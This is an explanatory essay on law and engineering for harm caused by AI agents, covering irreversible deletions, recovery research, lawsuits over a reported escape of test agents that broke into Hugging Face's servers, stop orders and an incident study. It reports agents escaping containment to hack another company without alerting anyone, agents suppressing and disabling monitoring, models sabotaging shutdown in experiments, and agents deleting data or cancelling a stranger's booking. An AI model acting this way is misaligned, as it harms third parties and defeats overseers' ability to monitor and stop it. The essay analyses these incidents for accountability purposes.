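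If the account is accurate, the harm was small but hard to repair. Gym staff could presumably have restored the member's place by hand, but only if someone had told them before the class, because the place was worthless afterwards. Compensation was also unlikely, because the member had no dealings with Bird or his agent and may never have learned why the place had gone.

### Irreversible actions under EU law

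The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents and regulates AI systems according to their risk. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent's autonomy creates a gap in that oversight, because the agent can send emails, move money or change databases without approval for each step. Irreversible actions make the gap harder to close, because someone who reviews them afterwards cannot undo them.

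The paper classes agents that screen job applicants as high-risk. Suppose such an agent wrongly rejects an applicant and the employer hires someone else. A review a month later may uncover the mistake and lead to compensation, but the employer could give the applicant that job only by taking it from the new hire. If a recruiter had to confirm each rejection before the agent sent it, the recruiter could have caught the mistake while the job was still open.

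The legal argument covers fewer cases than the general one. For coding agents, the paper lists mainly transparency duties and, for some products, cybersecurity duties, so the oversight rules would not ordinarily cover a deletion like Antigravity's. An agent that books gym classes is unlikely to count as high-risk either. The paper's practical advice is useful more widely. It recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of what an agent can do to outside systems, what data it handles and whom it affects. Providers need this inventory to know which of the agent's actions are irreversible. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

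### Deterrence of irreversible harm

Tort law, which covers wrongful injuries outside contract, has always dealt with harm that no court can undo. Courts award damages for deaths, and the prospect of paying them deters dangerous conduct before anyone dies. So even if protection must come before an AI agent acts, it need not be a technical control. Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that courts will impose strict liability, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

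This is a good objection to the argument as it stands. The argument's premise is that compensation does not replace the victim's loss, but deterrence depends on what the injurer pays. A large award for a death can deter carelessness even though it cannot make up for the death.

But courts have to award the right amount, and irreplaceable things are difficult to price. Suppose an agent that tidies folders deletes a family's only archive once in every 100,000 tasks, and the family would have paid $20,000 to keep it. The expected harm is 20 cents per task. If a court would award only $500, the developer's expected liability is half a cent per task. A check that costs one cent per task and prevents every such deletion would be well worth having, but the developer would lose money by adding it, even if the family always sues and the developer can always pay. Irreversibility therefore strengthens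 the case for a required safeguard mainly where courts are likely to undervalue the loss.

### Actions that are designed to be undone

Engineers can also design systems so that people can undo an agent's actions. Backups keep a copy of what an agent might destroy. Delayed deletion hides a file at once but erases it only after a set time, much as the Recycle Bin keeps files until someone empties it. With staged commitment, an agent prepares a change, and a separate step makes it final. For example, the agent might draft emails without sending them, fill a shopping cart without paying, or alter a copy of a database that someone later puts into service.

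Measures that make an action reversible have a large advantage over blocking controls, because they don't require anyone to recognize a harmful action when it happens. A recycle bin keeps every deleted file without blocking harmless deletions, so the user can decide later, when they know more, whether a deletion was a mistake.

Backups and waiting periods still have to exist before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can add reversal afterwards, because it depends on what the action left intact. They describe reversibility as "a property of what the agent is permitted to do". The Antigravity deletion supports their argument. Windows had a Recycle Bin, but the agent was permitted to run a command that bypassed it. Tassos's backup was safe because it was on another drive that the command did not touch. If an agent can erase the backups or skip the waiting period, someone also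 has to restrict its access or block those commands.

Delaying permanent deletion is useful only if someone notices the mistake in time. A company will notice within minutes that its customer database is gone, while a family might not look for its old photographs for a year. Keeping deleted files also creates a risk, in addition to using storage. People sometimes delete a file because they do not want it to exist, and somebody can steal a copy that is kept for another 30 days.

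Staged commitment can hold back an email, but neither it nor a backup can undo a disclosure once someone has read it, or a physical injury. When an action only changes data, the argument from irreversibility mostly supports using backups and delays that the agent cannot tamper with. It supports blocking much more strongly when an action reveals a secret or could injure someone.

### Repair by another agent

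Even when nobody has prepared a way to undo the harm, an agent may be able to limit the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this, and defines harm recovery as moving a computer from a harmful state to a safe one in the way that people would prefer. The preference matters because there is usually more than one way to recover. After installing malicious software, for instance, an agent could disconnect the machine from the network, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and start again.

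The researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their choices, and drew eight criteria from the answers, including speed, likelihood of success, side effects and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then used these criteria to judge 1,130 pairs of plans. People generally favored quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones, but they often disagreed. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

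The main test, BackBench, has 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. These come from 25 harmful situations, which the researchers ran once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one. The researchers compared three systems, all of which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025:

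- The base system simply tried to repair the harm.
- The rubric system drew up 10 plans, and a second model chose among them using the eight criteria.
- The reward-model system also drew up 10 plans, but a small model trained on the 1,130 human judgments chose the best one.

People then watched pairs of complete repair attempts and picked the better one. On a chess-style rating scale, the reward-model system finished 120 points above the base system and the rubric system 75 points above it. This corresponds to people preferring their repairs to the base system's 67% and 61% of the time. The advantage was clearest with the 15-step limit, which left less room for a poor plan.

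The experiment therefore gives good evidence that choosing among plans improves a repair, but much less about how often an agent can remove a harm, because one repair can be better than another and still leave most of the damage. In the chat example, the agent deleted the message, checked who still had access to the spreadsheet and posted it in the right channel. That ended the exposure but could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read the file. Li and colleagues accept that some damage is irreversible. They also told the agents that harm had occurred, so the experiment did not test whether agents would notice it themselves.

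Li and colleagues also acknowledge that good recovery tools could weaken the incentive to invest in prevention, and they want recovery to supplement safeguards rather than replace them. This risk is greatest where a company can repair its own customers' losses cheaply but does not repair other people's.

An agent also needs permission to repair harm, and the gym case suggests why granting it can be dangerous. The booking software let any user cancel another member's place without checking whether the user was entitled to, but it apparently did check when the agent tried to add the member back. If the agent had been allowed to rearrange the waitlist, it could have repaired the harm, but it could also have put Bird first.

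## Finding someone liable for what an AI agent did

If an AI agent removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist, then to win a lawsuit the stranger would have to name a person or company responsible for what the agent did. Claimants usually also have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that this fault caused the harm, and the court must have jurisdiction over the defendant. An AI agent can complicate each of these steps, though proving intent is probably the hardest.

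### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in an environment meant to contain them. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained confidential information. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

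A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued first, filing against OpenAI in a California court on September 29, as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant sue over a business practice that breaks another law, in this case California's computer-crime statute. LASST seeks an injunction against further unauthorized access but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

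A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have suffered a loss of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST points to dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public. That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a case a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting.

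California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He argues that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. The complaint also seeks civil penalties. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling in either suit.

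Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face. The courts may decide whether OpenAI broke California law without considering what the victim of such an attack could recover.

### A responsible person

Several parties may have shaped what an agent did. Axios lists the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Each can blame the others. If the agent runs on an open model, which anyone can download and alter, the model's maker may not know the agent exists.

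This step is easy in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set their tasks. Its remaining argument would be that the agents acted on their own. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the claim.

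It also leaves open how to divide responsibility when the developer, the deploying company and the user are separate parties. Courts have long divided damages among several wrongdoers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. In the PocketOS case, a court might have to divide responsibility among Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself.

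A victim who had no prior dealings with the agent may first have to find out whose agent it was. A website usually has an account name and a network address, and the address of a rented server identifies only the company that rents it out. Agent identifiers could connect an agent to the person or company behind it. An issuer would check who that is and give the agent a credential that other software can verify. The agent would present the credential to each website it uses, and the website would record it with each action. If the agent caused harm, the victim could ask a court to order the issuer to name the person or company responsible.

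A bill by House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would be a first step toward finding who is liable for an AI agent's actions. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the US standards agency, NIST, would have a year to write standards for identifying agents. Gottheimer wants companies to "know exactly who's behind them". The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

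Identifiers would have helped Hugging Face little. OpenAI's agents got in partly with stolen credentials, and an agent that presents a stolen credential leaves a trail to the wrong person. A website could refuse agents that have no identifier, but it would first have to tell an unidentified agent from a human visitor. Identifiers are more useful for agents that openly do ordinary business, such as booking classes or buying groceries.

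### Intent and the hacking laws

The central offenses in the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, require that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that the law can cover an AI agent acting on its own, because it is hard to attribute intent to one. When a human hacker breaks in, the same person forms the intent and gains the access. At OpenAI, by contrast, employees decided to run a test, and the agents then attacked another company.

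LASST's complaint, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, states that some agents recognized in their written reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written this while breaking into a competitor's servers, a prosecutor could use it to prove the employee's intent and, in many cases, attribute that intent to the company. It's an open question whether a court would treat text produced by a model the same way. According to the complaint, the agents also did not try to notify any human, which helps OpenAI if the case depends on what its staff knew.

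The federal law allows victims to sue and prosecutors to bring charges, but it excludes civil claims over negligently designed software. A victim who can prove only that the developer was careless therefore has to sue under another law.

LASST chose California's statute, which covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers did this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". A person is willfully blind if they believe something is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Under this approach, the court would assess the staff's state of mind rather than the agents', and courts are used to doing that for people.

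The evidence on that question is mixed. According to the complaint, OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that limit hacking in its released products. It took a compromised part of the test system offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7. The agents turned to Hugging Face on July 10. The decision to resume looks like willful blindness if the staff understood on July 5 what the agents had been doing, and like carelessness if they thought they were repairing an ordinary fault. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape, which allows for either. Carelessness can support a nuisance claim, but a claim under the computer-crime statute requires knowledge.

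### Fault when nobody intended the harm

Stanciuc also relays a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and current law might hold nobody responsible. Suppose a company tests an agent in an environment that outside experts have approved and watches it around the clock, but the agent escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about and damages a stranger's servers. Nobody intended the damage, so no one has committed a crime that requires intent. A negligence claim fails too because nobody was careless, and the victim can't sue the agent as they could sue a human burglar.

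The gap Weil describes may be wider than this example suggests, because American courts often refuse negligence damages to a stranger whose only loss is financial. But the allegations against OpenAI mostly fall outside the gap, since they describe careless testing rather than an accident that nobody could have prevented.

Strict liability would close the gap by making even careful defendants liable, but Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose it on the makers of a technology they see as useful. Apart from defective products, American courts mostly reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Courts have traditionally weighed an activity's danger against its value to the community when deciding whether it qualifies, so they would almost certainly exclude an agent that answers email.

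A test of hacking abilities with the usual filters removed is a closer case. Such tests are uncommon and dangerous to outsiders, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that ordinary precautions may not contain them. But they also have a value that blasting lacks, because developers use them to learn what a model can do before releasing it to the public. Calo's prediction seems more likely to hold for everyday agents than for these tests.

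Negligence is hard to judge because norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Pusateri complained that California's suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If so, that would support California's case that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, though OpenAI can argue that it was as careful as anyone in the business if no lab had solved it. Courts treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care but don't have to accept them, since a whole industry can be careless.

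### Causation

The claimant must also show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps between a developer's mistake and the harm, and the developer may be unable to explain why it took them.

Lior argues that a claim can succeed despite this opacity. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from the event, without examining the car's data. Courts have long reasoned this way about accidents that rarely happen without carelessness and that involve something the defendant controlled.

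OpenAI controlled the test. It is less clear that agents rarely escape unless someone has been careless. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Any of those incidents that came before the break-in should have warned the company, which helps to prove fault. But if agents also escape from well-run tests, an escape alone is weak evidence that this test was badly run. Carelessness is easier to infer when a car runs a red light, because everyone knows that careful drivers stop.

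The length of the Hugging Face attack makes causation easier to prove. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by LASST, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a first foothold to administrative control of several groups of servers. A working alarm would probably have given OpenAI's staff time to shut the test down, whereas nobody watching PocketOS's agent could have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. If the court finds that OpenAI should have had such an alarm, the company will struggle to argue that the alarm would have made no difference.

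An expert could also run the same agent on the same task many times, with and without the safeguard that the defendant omitted, which is impossible with a human wrongdoer. If harm follows in a share *a* of the runs without the safeguard and a share *b* of the runs with it, the safeguard would have prevented about (*a* − *b*)/*a* of the harms. For example, if an agent escaped in 40 of 100 runs without a filter and 4 of 100 with it, the filter would have prevented 90% of escapes. Civil courts decide whether the omission more likely than not caused the harm, so a claimant would have to show that the safeguard cuts the rate of harm by more than half. The experiment requires the original model and a close copy of its surroundings, which would be expensive to build for hundreds of agents. The results could also mislead if the model detected the test and behaved differently.

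Agents belonging to different companies could attack the same server, leaving the victim unable to tell which of them took the data. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show who had fired it, so the court held both men liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. Applied to AI agents, this rule would give careless companies a good reason to keep records that could clear them.

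### Logs and access to them

An agent can leave a much better record than a human wrongdoer. Its log may contain every instruction it received, every command it sent, the time of each, and the reasoning the model wrote. This could help a court establish who set the task, whether the agent departed from it, and when somebody could have noticed. But the company that built or ran the agent normally holds the log.

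Much of LASST's complaint comes from OpenAI's technical report and the METR report, both published on August 26. LASST would have had far less evidence if OpenAI had not disclosed what happened. Another developer that sees this may publish less after its own incident.

Courts can order a defendant to hand over evidence, and can assume that any evidence it destroyed was unfavorable. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI at the start of August, telling it to keep everything related to the intrusion. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

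A company may not give a useful answer to a demand for evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. If a state with subpoena powers has trouble getting the records, a private victim can expect at least as much trouble.

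Federal legislation could require companies to keep the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Lieu's office, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. They would also have to preserve telemetry, the automatic record of what the system did, and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An expert could use the weights to rerun the agent.

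Logs are reliable only if the agent can't interfere with them. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A separate system should therefore create and store the logs, as with the signed records that *Auditable Agents* proposes.

### A defendant within reach of the court

California easily brought OpenAI before a court in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters. Other claimants may find this harder, because an agent can do harm in a country where neither its developer nor its user has ever been. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian Medicare portal. An Australian claimant could sue at home, but if OpenAI refused to pay, the claimant would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

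An individual who runs an open model on rented servers under a false name is even harder to reach. A court can let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and then order hosting or payment companies to identify the defendant. California's complaint names "Does 1-100" alongside OpenAI, which leaves room to add defendants later. Such an order works when the company knows who its customer is and is within the court's reach. Otherwise, the claimant can try to sue the model's maker or the hosting company, but must prove that it was also at fault. Even a defendant the court can reach may be unable to pay.

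### Lawsuits in place of new rules

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than write new rules for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws work better than new regulation. This position is attractive because companies would have to pay for harm without the government deciding in advance how to build a safe model.

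Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what new legislation would do while Washington is gridlocked. He sees firms like his as acting almost as "private attorneys general". But Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

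Bessent's argument assumes that creators are liable, and Weil's gap is a problem for that assumption. It also assumes that victims know about the harm. Shavell argued for regulating pollution partly because people rarely sue over a harm that is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. Scholars who favor regulating AI can make the same argument. An agent that unfairly screens out job applicants may harm thousands of people, each of whom sees only one unexplained rejection. A regulator that can inspect all the decisions could find the pattern.

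Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident it knows about, so some victims of the other losses of control may not know that they have a claim. Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that current law does not require AI companies to report that someone has hacked or misused their most advanced models, as the Taiwanese journalist 葉 reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). Ohm also thought it hard to hold anyone liable for an agent's cybercrime if no human intended it.

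The White House has since moved some way toward requiring companies to report incidents. On October 9 its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. According to Stanciuc, the group warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Liability would work better if reporting were required, because people can't sue over an incident they don't know about.

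### Proposed changes to American law

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley's call for new AI regulation is at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

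The bill sets different tests for operators and developers, according to 葉. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

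The developer test would make a case like the one against OpenAI much simpler. A company that tests an agent's hacking abilities can hardly deny knowing that it might have some, so the dispute would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, and nobody would need to prove that an employee intended the attack. The operator test would help less, because what an operator knew beforehand may be almost as hard to prove as what it intended. A careful developer would still owe nothing, so the bill would not fully close Weil's gap.

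Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October, would go further by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under this rule, Hugging Face would still have to connect its losses to OpenAI's agents, but it would not have to show what a careful AI company does during a test.

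An earlier bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, takes the more familiar approach of applying product liability law to AI systems. Private claimants and attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product. The bill would make clear that AI systems are products, but claimants would usually have to prove that the system was defective.

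### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that the maker was careless.

The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, a situation close to Lior's red light example. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. When a maker is outside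 the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU.

| Measure | What would become easier | What the claimant would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | No need to prove intent to break in | The operator knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | No need to prove intent to break in | Safeguards were not reasonable, and the developer knew or should have known the agent could hack |
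| CLAIM Act draft | No need to prove a lack of reasonable care | The developer's AI caused the harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No need to prove fault; courts can presume a defect or causation | Damage of a kind the directive covers, and a defect and causation where no presumption applies |

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It compensates individuals, not companies, for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. It also applies only to products that someone has put on the market or into service, and the agents in the break-in ran on experimental models. A family whose photographs an agent deleted would have a better chance of compensation, though the directive mainly covers financial losses and leaves sentimental value to national law.

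The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to prove fault and causation under whichever country's ordinary law applied.

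## Legal orders that stop a system while harm is under way

Damages compensate for a loss that has already happened, but courts and agencies can also order someone to stop. An order that halts a harmful AI agent partway through protects everyone the agent has not yet reached, which is a serious objection to the view that law comes too late for AI agents.

How much harm an order can prevent depends on whether the harm builds up over time or happens all at once. Suppose a faulty agent wrongly rejects 50 job applicants a day and would continue for a year if nobody stopped it. An order that takes four months to obtain would still prevent about two-thirds of the rejections. An order would have come too late to save PocketOS's database, but it could have stopped the same product from deleting someone else's a week later.

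### Kinds of order and the time they take

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, reviews the existing powers in *The Law of Stop*. They differ greatly in speed.

| Order | Example | Clock starts when | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim injunction | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Amazon sues | About four months |
| Agency suspension | Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX | The second airliner crashes | Three days |
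| Deletion order | Everalbum's face-recognition models | The agency issues its order | Up to 90 days |
| Statutory takedown | TAKE IT DOWN Act | A platform receives a valid request | Up to 48 hours |
| Export-control directive | Claude Fable 5 | The developer receives the letter | Under five hours |

An interim injunction is a court order that applies until the court can decide the case. In US federal courts, a claimant must show that it will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

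Amazon used this procedure against an AI agent. It sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Assistant, a browser feature that shops on Amazon through the user's own account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the trial court granted the injunction on March 9, 2026, because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. But the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, Retail Insight Network reports, and then overturned it on August 4. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains that the appeals court thought it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the tool's help. To grant an interim order, a court has to make an early guess about the law, which is hard when the law on agents is so new.

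Agencies can often act without going to court first. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX before investigators had established why two of the aircraft had crashed, letting only planes already in the air finish their flights. California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Both agencies could move quickly by withdrawing the official permission that airliners and driverless taxis need to operate, but most software agents need no such permission.

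A suspension can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A judge blocked it because the government had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second moratorium with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

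Deletion orders require a company to delete data or models it already has. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum to delete face data and the face-recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. The FTC also gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid 45 days to delete its facial-recognition data and models, and barred it from using such systems in its stores for five years. These orders prevent further use, but models are quick to copy and outsiders can't easily tell whether a copy survives, so the agency has to rely largely on the company's sworn statement that it has complied.

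Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, a person who appears in an intimate image published without their consent can ask a platform to remove it without going to court. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of the request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of. The FTC enforces the rule. The 48 hours start only after the victim has discovered the image and reported it, and strangers can save copies until it is removed. Still, this process is much faster than a lawsuit, and it works here because the wrong is easy to define. A similar rule for agents would need an equally clear trigger.

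### Four questions about a power to stop

Perez argues that any power to stop a system depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What can technically be stopped, and how quickly?
2. Who may stop it?
3. What evidence justifies stopping it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in the decision?

Anyone may stop an escalator by pressing its red button, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognize. Even so, people may not act. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

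Stopping an AI agent may require action in more than one place. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt it: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them. If a developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a customer cuts off one tool, the program may find another. Interrupting the agent at any of these places also can't recall an email it has already sent.

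The agent may also interfere with the shutdown. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial and don't show how common this is in ordinary use, but they are a good reason to put the means of stopping an agent where the agent can't tamper with it.

The power to stop an agent should be shared widely enough that a person who sees the danger can act on it, but not so widely that anyone can sabotage a useful system. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

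For the last two questions, the law mostly relies on the company it regulates. A developer or a business using an agent typically decides for itself whether the danger is great enough to justify stopping the agent, and its own records are the main evidence. An airline also depends on its aircraft's manufacturer, but it has its own engineers to inspect the aircraft, and independent investigators examine crashes. Businesses that use AI models can't inspect them in that way.

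### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez then used the AI Incident Database to examine what had stopped AI systems in practice. A snapshot from May 2026 contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance and decided some of the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

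Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organizations, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts. Agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 were technical cut-offs that acted in real time.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, no stop was in place, though one was possible. In 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. Perez's main example is COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts kept using it after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution had the job of suspending it. In the remaining 126, the technology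 was missing. For instance, a security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping mall had no means of detecting the danger in time.

The results look very different for agentic systems, which in Perez's classification include self-driving cars. Assistive systems help a person make a decision. The table combines his published counts with figures calculated from his percentages.

| Outcome | Non-agentic (883) | Assistive (210) | Agentic (120) | All (1,213) |
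|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 155 | 48 | 38 | 241 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 | 340 |
| Legal authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 | 506 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 | 126 |

For agentic systems, only 5 of the 35 gaps were legal. In the other 30, a court order would have been useless because nobody had the means to carry it out, which supports the case for technical controls. But in more incidents, 47, someone had the means to stop the system and did not use it. A control that acts without waiting for a person or a legal duty to act might have helped in those cases.

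Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. The difference remained after Perez controlled for the type of harm. He can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous.

### Limits of the incident study

The two models agreed only moderately. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and about feasibility in 60%. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 out of 1, though such scores tend to be low when most cases fall into one category. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. The overall rate of incidents without a stop is fairly robust, since it was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

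The large share of legal gaps is much less certain. Perez's coding rules automatically counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Without those cases, the legal share of all gaps falls from 80% to 67%. If they were counted as technical gaps instead, the share would be 41%. This would be reasonable because Perez accepts in the coding rules that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content beforehand.

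The figures for agentic systems depend less on the convention, but they cover few cases. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the reversal is mainly a finding about vehicles and robots. It may well hold for agents that delete files or spend money, but six cases are weak evidence for that.

The definition of a stop is also debatable. The shopping mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already complete. He did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. Under a stricter definition, he would probably have recorded even fewer stops.

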